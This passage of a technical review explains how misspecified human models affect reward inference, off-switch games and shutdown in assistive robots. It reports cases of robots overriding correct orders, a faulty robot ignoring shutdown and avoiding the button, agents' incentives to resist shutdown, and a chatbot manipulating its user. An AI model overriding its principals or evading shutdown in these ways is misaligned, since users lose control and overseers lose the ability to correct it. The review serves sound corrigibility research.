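
value of a situation = the highest, over all actions, of the average of (reward now + γ × value of the next situation)

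The average is over the situations an action might lead to, and γ is the discount factor. A computer starts from any guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle. Changing one part of the formula produces a model of a user with a particular bias.

| Part of the formula | Change | Resulting user |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the highest value | Softened, using β | Boltzmann-rational |
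| Probabilities of what happens next | Raised to a power, then rescaled | Overestimates or underestimates their own control |
| Probabilities of what happens next | Tilted towards good or bad outcomes | Optimist or pessimist |
| Reward | Compressed, with extra weight on losses | Loss-averse |
| Sum of present and future reward | Partly replaced by the larger of the two | Cares mainly about the best moment |
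| Discounting | Steeper, cut off after a few steps, or hyperbolic | Short-sighted |

Each bias has an adjustable strength. For example, if a user's steps go where they intend 80% of the time and to each side 10% of the time, squaring these probabilities and rescaling them gives a user who believes steps go as intended 97% of the time.

Chan and colleagues tested these users on 20 small random problems, each with 10 situations and 2 actions. Three of the situations gave rewards, each with four possible values, so the robot chose among 64 reward functions. It watched the user for 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so none of its errors came from approximating the calculation. The researchers then used an icy 5 × 5 grid with holes and 25 possible reward functions, and the driving simulation mentioned earlier.

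The robot's score is its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true reward function. The score is 0 if the robot is certain and correct, and 4.16 if it gives 64 reward functions equal probability.

### Worse than no inference

On the random problems, a robot that treated every user as Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10, did far worse than one with the correct model. This gap was much larger than the differences between biases when the robot modelled each one correctly. In some cases the robot would have done better to ignore the user and keep its prior. The robot also did much worse with the wrong model in the driving simulation.

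Evidence can make a robot's inference worse when its model of the user is wrong. Suppose the user of the cup-and-bottle arm wants the bottle, on the right, but thinks the joystick is reversed and so pushes left three times. The robot starts with an even prior, which gives a log loss of 0.69. At β = 1, the three pushes lower the probability it assigns to the bottle to 0.05 and raise its log loss to 3.05. If the robot's model had included the user's mistake, the same pushes would have lowered its log loss to 0.05.

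A designer will rarely know a user's bias this exactly. Chan and colleagues tested a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and in many cases it still did much better than a robot that assumed Boltzmann rationality. They also tried two kinds of short-sighted user, one who ignores everything beyond a few steps and one who discounts the future steeply. A robot that mistook either kind for the other still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So a designer who knows that a user is short-sighted may not have to measure exactly how short-sighted, although the simulated users had only one bias each.

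### What biased behaviour reveals

After watching 30 steps, a robot that knew its user's bias could learn more from a biased user than from a rational one. This was true for at least one strength of every type of bias except loss aversion, and an optimistic user was the most informative. The researchers had expected rational users to be the easiest to learn from.

A rational user often does the same thing under many different rewards. Suppose a user chooses between a drink, worth some positive amount θ, and nothing. A rational user always takes the drink, so the robot never learns how much the drink is worth. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 88% of the time if θ is 2. After watching enough choices, the robot can estimate θ from how often the user turns down the drink.

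This is also why the robot learned more from short-sighted drivers in the driving simulation. Each driver had one of four equally likely reward functions, which differed in how much the driver minded departing from a target speed. The robot's log loss was 0.690 for drivers who planned three steps ahead, 0.824 for five and 1.383 for seven. Learning nothing would score 1.386, so the robot learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted drivers. The other two scores are close to those for sorting the reward functions into groups: 0.693 for two pairs, and 0.824 for singling out one and leaving the other three tied. Among the short-sighted drivers, only those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake.

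Chan and colleagues also ran an algorithm that returns a single best estimate of the reward. For the drivers who planned seven steps ahead, the estimate had a cosine similarity of only 0.350 to the true reward, where 1 is a perfect match. A car that optimised this estimate still scored 0.856, on a scale where carrying straight on at a constant speed scores 0 and the best possible drive scores 1. The algorithm started its search from the true reward, which makes these figures look better than they otherwise would, but they show that an inferred reward can look badly wrong and still lead to fairly good behaviour.

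None of this helps a robot that doesn't know the bias. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot needs a precise model of a user's irrationality to benefit from it rather than just limit the damage.

### A tiny error in exactly the wrong place

The users for whom the Boltzmann assumption failed were often far from Boltzmann-rational. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan study how the error in the inferred goal changes as the gap between the model and the user shrinks. They measure the gap by the KL divergence, which is the log of the ratio of the user's real probability of taking an action to the model's probability, averaged over the actions the user really takes. It is zero when the model is right. They measure the error in the goal by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

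Hong and colleagues first prove that a tiny error in the human model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of recorded actions, there is a user who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, in every situation and under every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest that the range of possible rewards allows.

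Their illustration of the proof can be adapted to a joystick that can take any position from 0, fully left, to 1, fully right. The parameter θ also runs from 0 to 1 and represents which end the user prefers. The user is Boltzmann-rational, except that if they strongly prefer the left, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to push the joystick to any given point in one tiny interval at the far right. If this interval is a trillionth of the joystick's travel, the user lands in it less than once in a thousand pushes, and the KL divergence is below 0.02. But if the robot's only record is one of these pushes, it infers that the user prefers the far right.

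The user's bias has to occur exactly at the recorded actions, as though someone had chosen it after seeing the data. Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely to arise in practice. Their proof requires each recorded action to be the user's most probable one, but this condition is weaker than it seems because, with continuous actions, a single point can have the highest probability density even if the user almost never chooses an action near it.

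### When the error stays in proportion

Their second result is more hopeful:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The right-hand average covers only the situations the user gets into under their true reward, so errors in the model elsewhere don't count. The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. For any action, the curve of its log probability against the reward parameter must bend downwards everywhere by at least c, so it can have only one peak. In the paper's example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla.

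The robot picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable under its model. With plenty of data, the true reward fits those actions worse than the chosen one by at most the KL divergence, because no reward could improve the fit by more than that. Since the curve bends by at least c, a reward that fits almost as well as the best one must be close to it, which gives the bound.

How tight the bound is depends on c, which has to hold across every reward the robot considers. Suppose θ is how much more the user values the cup than the bottle. The true θ is 1 and the user's β is 1, but the robot assumes a β of 2. The KL divergence is 0.083. The robot infers a θ of 0.5, because doubling β and halving the reward predict the same pushes, so the squared error is 0.25. If the robot considers values of θ from 0 to 2, c is about 0.07 and the bound is 2.3. If it considers values from 0 to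 5, c drops to about 0.0002 and the bound is about 900, even though the squared error can't exceed 25. c drops for the same reason that rational users are uninformative, which is that someone with a very strong preference pushes left almost every time, whether θ is 4 or 5.

Log-concavity can also fail outright. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid where going up is the best action if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. If the robot sees the user go up, two separate ranges of θ explain the action, and a slight error in its model of the user could move its estimate from one range to the other.

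Two further results cover particular biases. If the user has false beliefs about what actions do, the KL divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (largest error in the believed probabilities)

For a short-sighted user, the last factor is instead the difference between the robot's and the user's discount factors, and (1 − γ)² becomes (1 − the robot's factor) × (1 − the user's factor). Both limits grow in proportion to the bias, so under log-concavity a slightly larger bias can't produce an unlimited error. They are also very loose. With the settings of the researchers' grid tests (five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98), the multiplier for false beliefs is 75,000.

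The tests therefore give more reason for optimism than the size of the bounds does. In three grids, a simulated user could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Hong and colleagues gradually made the user more overconfident about moving as intended or, separately, more short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew smoothly, and less than proportionally to the KL divergence. Overconfidence caused a larger error in one grid than in the others, but it also changed the user's behaviour more there, so the KL divergence was a better guide to the error than the strength of the bias.

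They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game, where the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad. One set of simulated players misjudged how strongly the thrusters would move the craft sideways, and another had not finished learning the game.

In the last test, Hong and colleagues pooled recorded games from 10 real players and used behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict people's actions directly from the situations they were in. Like the players, the cloned model tended to crash before it had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the robot a human model that mixed near-optimal play with the cloned play. As the share of cloned play rose, the error in the inferred pad position fell, with no sign of a sudden failure.

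This is less reassuring than a test on people would be. The clone stood in for the user, so the robot's model was correct by construction at the end of the scale. Pooling the games also removed the differences between the players. In all these tests the robot had to infer only a single number, which leaves little room for a strange reward that happens to fit.

### Errors that do not change the best behaviour

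Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the human model are harmless when the robot has unlimited data and can infer any reward function. They use two standards for harmlessness. The looser one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank every possible policy in the same order.

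| Human model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the user sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

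The same result for causal entropy appears in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

The middle row helps explain the losses Chan and colleagues found. A Boltzmann-rational model can cope with a user who makes mistakes in an odd pattern, provided the best action is still the most common one. That condition fails for a user who has the joystick backwards or who heads for the nearest reward when a farther one is better, because the most common action is then a mistake. It also fails for users who can't take the best action, as in the choice-set errors described earlier.

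Both standards require the robot to have exactly the right discount factor and model of what actions do. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that if these were only slightly wrong, the inferred reward would still lead to similar behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that this is not guaranteed. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for most unrelated pairs. However small the error in the robot's discount factor, no bound below 0.5 is guaranteed on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one.

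For example, suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and add three terms to the user's reward: 900 for entering the kitchen, −100 for each further step spent there and −1,000 for leaving. If the user enters and leaves on the next step, these terms add up to 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, and they cancel for longer visits too. They never affect behaviour at this discount factor, so the robot can't tell from the user's actions whether the true reward includes them. At a discount factor of 0.91, however, the terms for the short visit add up to −10, which is enough to keep anyone out of the kitchen if a drink is worth 1. A robot that is wrong about the discount factor by 0.01 could therefore infer a reward that fits everything the user did but makes fetching a drink a mistake at the user's real discount factor.

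Slightly wrong assumptions about the dynamics create a similar gap between the inferred goal and the user's actual goal. For example, a bonus for slipping and a penalty for not slipping can cancel out on average at the slip rate the robot assumes, but not at the real rate.

These are worst cases, and one bizarre reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate point out that the results may not hold if the robot considers a narrower range of rewards, though the range must still include the true reward. Most people's rewards don't include a penalty of 1,000 for leaving the kitchen, and a robot that preferred simple rewards would be unlikely to infer one.

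Their 2024 paper also proves that tiny changes in behaviour can correspond to the largest possible error in the ranking, for any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 values the cup by 0.001 more than the bottle. They push towards the cup 50.025% of the time, and would do so 49.975% of the time if they preferred the bottle by the same amount. A tiny error in the model could therefore reverse the robot's conclusion, which counts as a distance of 1. But fetching the wrong object would leave this user only 0.001 worse off. Because Skalse and Abate measure the ranking and not how much is at stake, they treat this mistake as seriously as bringing pills to someone who badly wants a drink.

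### Users who are nearly optimal

Watching a user in several settings can remove some of the ambiguity that these counterexamples depend on. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) build on earlier proofs that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different settings can resolve the ambiguity. Their robot chooses where to watch next, for example after someone changes the weight or friction of an object. They measure the reward lost when the robot acts on what it has inferred, including in settings where it hasn't seen the user.

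For users who aren't quite optimal, they prove that, up to constant factors:

reward lost ≤ error from limited data + reward that the user's own behaviour loses

More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. The robot ends up roughly as good as the person it watched. If only β is wrong, the second term grows at most with the square of the error in β, so halving that error cuts the term's upper limit to a quarter.

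The result applies only if a single reward very close to the true one explains the user's behaviour in every setting. For a ten-step task with β = 1, features no larger than 1 and reward weights of overall size 1, the robot's β must be within about 1% of the user's. The condition also rules out many of the biases above. For example, a user who misunderstands the joystick may seem to want different things in different rooms, so that no single reward fits their behaviour.

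### Do the results conflict?

The disagreement is sharpest over the discount factor. Hong and colleagues found that a slightly wrong discount factor did little harm, while Skalse and Abate proved that it can ruin the inferred reward. Both can be right because they let the robot infer different things. In the grid tests, only the value of the goal was unknown, so the robot could not wrongly infer a reward for entering kitchens. The theory behind those tests also rules out such extra rewards, because it assumes that exactly one reward fits the records best.

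| Work | Distance between user and model | Rewards the robot can infer | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Often large | A list of 4 to 64 | Log loss |
| Hong and colleagues | From zero upwards | In the tests, one number | Squared distance between parameters |
| Skalse and Abate | Any, including tiny | Any reward function | Change in the ranking of policies, in the worst case |
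| Villin and colleagues | Very small | Weights on known features | Reward lost |

The hopeful results are more relevant to an assistive robot that chooses between a few known objects, because its situation is closer to the first two rows. Skalse and Abate's counterexamples point to a greater risk for a robot that learns a full reward function from scratch. Shortening the list of goals reduces that risk but makes it more likely that the user's real goal is missing.

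The results of Chan and colleagues and Hong and colleagues seem to conflict mostly because their users differ in how far they are from the model. At β = 1, a user who has the joystick backwards has a KL divergence of 0.46 from the Boltzmann-rational model, more than five times the 0.083 that came from doubling β. At β = 5, the same user's divergence is 4.9. A bound proportional to the KL divergence allows large errors for such users, so severe failures with strongly biased users are compatible with mild failures when the model is nearly correct.

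The choice of measure explains much of the rest. Skalse and Abate object that the squared distance between two rewards can be huge even when they rank all policies identically, and tiny even when they rank them in opposite orders. For example, the robot that assumed a β of 2 for a user with a β of 1 had a squared error of 0.25, but the reward it inferred ranked all policies correctly. Hong and colleagues themselves list more robust measures of similarity as future work.

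Measuring error by log loss can lead to yet another conclusion about a wrong β. Suppose the cup-and-bottle robot assumes a β of 5 when the user's true β is 1. After one push, its average log loss is 1.35, about twice the 0.69 of a robot that ignores the user. It still picks the same object as a robot with the correct β, because both pick the one the user pushed towards. But it is 99% sure of its choice when it should be 73% sure. This overconfidence does no harm if the robot just fetches its best guess, but it could do a lot of harm if the robot uses its confidence to decide whether to override the user.

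## When does a wrong human model make a robot override a correct order?

Suppose the cup-and-bottle arm has learned that its user wants the pill bottle on nine evenings out of ten, so it starts with a belief of 0.90 in the bottle and 0.10 in the cup. This evening the user wants a drink and correctly pushes left, towards the cup. If the robot assumes β = 1, the push raises its belief in the cup only to 0.23, so the robot overrides the order and reaches for the bottle. If it assumes β = 5, the same push raises the belief to 0.94 and the robot reaches for the cup.

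Each push to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the cup by exp(β). The odds start at 1 to 9, so the user has to push more than ln 9 / β (about 2.2 / β) times before the robot obeys.

| β that the robot assumes | Probability it gives to a correct push | Pushes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1 |

A robot that overrates its user makes the opposite mistake of carrying out the user's slips. Suppose the nine-in-ten figure is accurate and the robot acts after a single push. At β = 1 it goes for the bottle whichever way the user pushes, and at β = 5 it follows the push. The table shows how often each robot fetches the right object.

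| User's true β | Robot assumes β = 1 | Robot assumes β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 73% |
| 5 | 90% | 99% |

If fetching either wrong object is equally bad, the robot should follow a single push only when it trusts the user's hand more than its own guess. Here that means comparing the 0.73 or 0.99 in its human model with the 0.90 in its prior. An error in either number can lead to a wrong override, so a robot with exactly the right β will still ignore a correct push if its prior is too confident. (An arm that shares control of the joystick need not choose outright, because it can blend the push with its guess.)

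### Asking first

The arm in this example has to act on the push it gets. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can check with a person first. The robot wants to do whatever is best for the person but doesn't know how much the person would value a certain action. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, leaving the person no chance to stop it.
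- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A software assistant could book an expensive hotel for Alice. It treats every value of the booking to her between −40 and 60 as equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more than booking without asking because Alice prevents the bad bookings, which have a 40% probability and an average loss of 20.

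Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting or switching off. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm. A robot that is certain of the action's value has nothing to learn by asking, and asking leaves it worse off if the person might answer wrongly.

The gain from asking is also small when the assistant is confident. If the value to Alice lies between −10 and 90, the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Asking is then worth 40.5 and booking at once is worth 40. Neth shows that a small chance of a misleading answer is enough to make booking without asking the better choice. In this case the chance only has to exceed about 1.2%, whether the assistant mishears Alice or she misstates what she wants. By the same calculation, the less confident assistant in the first version should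 ask unless more than about 31% of her answers are misleading.

The robot can override a correct order even when it calculates that the order is probably right. Suppose that 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, and that the confident assistant can act against her answer. When she refuses, it calculates that the refusal is 84% likely to be genuine. It books the hotel anyway, because she would gain 45 on average if she wants it and lose only 5 if she doesn't.

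### What kind of mistakes the person makes

Neth's Alice is as likely to give a misleading answer about a disastrous hotel as about one she hardly cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This difference can decide whether the assistant asks. In the version where the assistant is 90% sure, a Boltzmann-rational Alice with β = 1 would answer wrongly about 1.4% of the time, nearly always about hotels that make little difference to her. Asking her is worth 40.48, so the assistant asks. If she were instead wrong 1.4% of the time about every hotel, asking would be worth only 39.9, and the assistant would book without asking.

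For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the advantage of asking over the better of the other two choices:

advantage of asking = σ² × (average rate at which approval rises with value) − |μ| × (probability that the person reverses the robot's choice)

The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's approval depends closely on the value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person reversed its choices at random. Here are some values for an action with an average value of 1. A large β here means a reliable person, which is the reverse of the paper's convention.

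| Robot's uncertainty | Person with β = 1 | Person with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | −0.13 | 0.07 |
| σ = 2 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The robot acts without asking only in the top left cell, where it is fairly confident in its own choice and doubts the person's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. The car can work out what it should do and the toddler can't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

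They add that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose judgement is as good as anyone's. An assistive robot could easily mistake a problem with the hand for a problem with judgement if it learns a low β from someone's unsteady joystick control and uses the same β to interpret their stop button. A safer design would estimate the reliability of each control separately.

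Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to ask but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### The game without special assumptions

The formula depends on a normal distribution and on Boltzmann-rational mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove both assumptions. They represent an unreliable person as a rational one who sometimes has exactly the opposite preferences, which lets them apply standard game theory. The robot's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the person's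 reliability in each case. Acting at once beats asking if

P(good) × P(refuses a good action) × average gain > P(bad) × P(refuses a bad action) × average loss

(The paper misprints this condition in a form that can never hold. The version here follows from its proof.)

The condition includes only refusals, because when the person approves, the robot does what it would have done anyway. The robot's estimate of how often its user refuses good actions is therefore especially important. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure about the hotel, and Alice refuses every bad booking but also, out of caution, one good booking in ten. The left side is 0.9 × 0.1 × 45 = 4.05 and the right side is 0.1 × 1 × 5 = 0.5, so the assistant would book without asking, even though Alice would refuse any bad booking.

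Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is odd to model human error as a person sometimes trying to get the worst outcome, and that the robot in this version never learns the person's preferences. In their model, the robot learns from a set of the person's past choices, and the person makes mistakes mainly between options of similar value. They still find that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, so this part of the original result does not depend on the earlier model of error.

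### Overrides that no wrong model causes

A robot may also act without asking because it has information the user lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that helps a user delete files. Only the user can see whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant can see which version the code it has obtained is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

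| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair do better if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since old code at worst fails harmlessly. The user can then infer from the question that the code is new. This policy is worth 1.75 on average, so not asking can be better even when the user is perfectly rational and the assistant's model of the user is correct.

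Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often, even though either change seems an obvious remedy for overrides. An override is therefore not proof that the human model is wrong.

In the original game, the person's answer is also the robot's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Many assistive robots have other sources, such as a camera or a record of past evenings. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends both on where the robot can get information and on how accurately it judges its own uncertainty.

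### Why obedience falls as the robot learns

In the off-switch game the robot makes one decision, whereas a user gives an assistive robot many orders. Milli and colleagues use two measures to study how a robot responds to those orders. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order. Autonomy advantage is the average extra reward the robot earns compared with a blindly obedient robot, which follows every order. A robot can have a positive autonomy advantage only if it sometimes disobeys, because when it follows an order it earns the same reward as the blindly obedient robot.

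Suppose the cup-and-bottle robot starts with an even prior, and the user wants the same object throughout. After each push the arm makes one move, worth 1 if it goes towards that object and 0 if it goes the other way. The user's β is 1, and the robot knows this. A blindly obedient robot moves towards the wanted object 73% of the time, however long it works with this user. A robot that infers the goal moves in the direction of most of the pushes so far, so a mistaken push doesn't change its move if enough earlier pushes were correct.

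| Push | Obedience | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 11th | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| In the long run | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Obedience falls because the robot learns to recognise the user's mistakes. In the long run it follows only the correct orders, which are 73% of them. Milli and colleagues prove that the same happens in their more general setting, where the available actions change at every step, as long as the robot's estimate of the reward converges on the truth. They also prove that the optimal robot chooses the action that is best under its average estimate of θ, given all the orders so far. If its model is correct, this robot can't do worse on average than a blindly obedient one, since it could always choose to follow every order.

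A less reliable user gives the robot more mistakes to correct, so the eventual advantage is larger. It also takes longer to appear, because each order gives less information about the goal.

### Wrong β and the maximum-likelihood robot

These guarantees require a correct model of the user. Milli and colleagues compare two kinds of robot when β is wrong. The first is the best robot just described, which combines the user's orders with a prior. The second uses maximum likelihood, so it ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes the orders most probable.

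A wrong β can change what the first robot does, as it did with the pill bottle, but never what the maximum-likelihood robot does. As in the earlier example of a robot that assumed a β of 2 instead of 1, the inferred reward is the wrong size but still ranks the actions in the same order. In the nine-to-one example, a maximum-likelihood robot would follow the first push to the left whether it assumed a β of 0.2 or 5.

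Milli and colleagues also prove that if any robot that infers θ would obey a Boltzmann-rational user's first order, a maximum-likelihood robot would too. They see this as a reason to prefer the maximum-likelihood robot to the theoretically best one, since the former gives the user the benefit of the doubt before it has learned much.

A maximum-likelihood robot, however, ignores what it knew beforehand. If the user's β is 1 and the nine-in-ten prior is accurate, it fetches the right object 73% of the time after one push, whereas a robot that used the prior would do so 90% of the time. The protection is also limited, because the proof requires a reward whose overall size can vary freely, which a short list of fixed goals may not allow. A maximum-likelihood robot is also no better than any other at helping a user who has the joystick backwards, because that problem isn't caused by the size of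 β.

### Missing and surplus features

A robot whose model of the user omits a feature the user cares about can do worse than one that simply obeys. For example, the earlier arm carries water by a four-step or six-step path, and it considers only that the user prefers short paths or long ones (−1 or +1 per step, with β = 1).

On the first five evenings, the table is empty and the user orders the short path, which raises the odds that the user prefers short paths to about 22,000 to 1. On the sixth evening, a laptop is in the way, and the user orders the long path. The odds fall only to about 3,000 to 1, so the robot treats the order as a slip and carries the water over the laptop. A robot that always obeyed would have been right on all six evenings.

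The robot takes the long path if it also considers a third possible goal, under which the user prefers short paths but loses 4 if the water crosses the laptop. The first five orders fit this goal exactly as well as they fit a plain preference for short paths, but the sixth fits it much better.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where ten features determined the reward. A maximum-likelihood robot that lacked some of the features disobeyed more than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could be negative. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct list, because it could more often find a reward that explained the latest order. It still earned more than a blindly obedient robot. The researchers conclude that designers should err on the side of giving the robot too many features.

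This only seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, whose counterexamples depend on the robot being able to infer almost any reward. Their strange rewards would stop the robot's estimate from converging on the truth, but the extra features in these simulations didn't. Adding features that a user might plausibly care about, such as laptops and spills, is much safer than allowing every conceivable reward.

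A robot that acts on an inferred θ will never follow an order if no θ it considers makes that order the best action. The water-carrying arm would be in this position if its designer removed the preference for long paths.

### A sign error and a shutdown button

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines how a robot responds to a shutdown order when its reward function contains a programming error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

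There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This gives 2 or 54, both more than 1, so whatever the faulty robot believes about θ, it takes the risky action regardless of the human's orders. θ is 1 in half of these cases, so the loss of 50 has a probability of 5% and contributes −2.5 to the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9, and the average is negative however well the human gives orders.

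Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the risky choice. The faulty robot ignores this order too, because it still expects 2 or 54 from carrying on. The result changes only if the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can then order the safe action first and a shutdown if the robot disobeys. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

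Even this fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the button works. The faulty robot expects to lose reward if the human shuts it down, so it takes another route to the risky outcome, and the expected loss of 2.5 returns. Carey considers two ways to remove the incentive:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot stop, but the working robot shuts down as well and does nothing useful.
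- A reward equal to whatever the robot would otherwise have earned makes it indifferent to the button. This works if avoiding the button costs the robot slightly more than not avoiding it, and fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain.

In this example, the robot's description of the reward is wrong, not its model of the human's behaviour. The robot reasonably assumes that the human gives the best order more than 99% of the time. The example is still relevant to wrong human models because the guarantees of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Milli and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are right given the evidence, and either error breaks that assumption. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same failure with little change to the example, and a wrong discount rate could cause related ones.

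A wrong human model can make a stop button ineffective in much the same way. Suppose a user wants the pill bottle but mixes up left and right on the joystick, and pushes left six times. The arm moves towards the cup, so the user presses stop. If the robot treats the stop as one more action from a user with β = 1, its estimate of the probability that the user wants the cup falls only from 0.998 to 0.993. The correction has little effect because the robot interprets it with the same model that caused the mistake.

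### Inferred intent or a separate stop

The case for inferring intent is strongest where following the order would clearly harm the user. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when it isn't safe. Inference also helps where orders are noisy and mistakes do little harm. For a user with β = 1, a blindly obedient arm moves in the wrong direction 27% of the time.

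Stop orders are different because ignoring a genuine stop is usually much worse than stopping by mistake. Suppose that stopping when the user didn't mean it wastes a few seconds and has a penalty of 0.1, while ignoring a genuine stop has a penalty of 10. A robot that weighs these penalties should carry on only if it is more than 99% sure that the stop was a slip. The robot in the backwards-joystick example passed that threshold, reaching 99.3% after six pushes and a stop, and it was wrong. If the threshold were higher, a few more misread pushes would be enough to pass it.

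*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally compares two kinds of robot. The first shuts down whenever the human tells it to, makes sure that the human asks when a shutdown is needed, and remains safe to shut down. The second decides for itself when to shut down and may ignore what the human says. Both avoid harm on average if the second also remains safe to shut down. When the second robot is uncertain enough about what the human wants, it can succeed only by obeying, so it behaves like the first. The two differ when the second robot is confident, which is also when a wrong human model does the most damage.

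They also differ if the human's values change. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot can manipulate its user, do the opposite of what the user asks and still shut down exactly when it should. That doesn't help a user who comes to care about being obeyed. The first kind of robot also has a drawback, since someone has to supervise it.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the robot even if the reward, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to damage or avoid the module, and some incentive to keep it. These incentives are hard to create. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even if they must give something up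 to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a different approach, in which a shutdown instruction accompanies the human's preferences about the task, and the preferences about shutdown and about the task may not depend on each other.

A wheelchair-mounted arm that only plans how to reach for objects has few ways to evade a switch that bypasses its planner, so a separate stop seems clearly better than an inferred one. The designer still has to decide what the stop should do. Cutting the power to an arm holding hot tea could scald the user, so the arm should probably freeze and keep its grip. Carey and Everitt make a similar point about a system that runs an electricity network, which may be dangerous to switch off directly.

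A separate stop also limits the damage when a robot acts on an order that nobody gave. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) describes a user who told a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, that its explanation was no use. The robot's language model generated a question about whether the user meant it to move one metre left, and a second model then made the robot walk before the user had answered.

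For other orders, the robot can object before it overrides. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* proposes letting the user who gave the order overrule the objection. In the nine-to-one example, the robot that assumes β = 1 could say it was about to fetch the pills and ask whether that was right. If it assumes β = 5 for spoken answers, a single "no, the cup" would raise its belief in the cup from 0.23 to 0.98. This would spare the user two more joystick pushes, but the robot would have to be right about how reliably it hears speech.

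## How do shared-control robots weigh their guess against the user's input?

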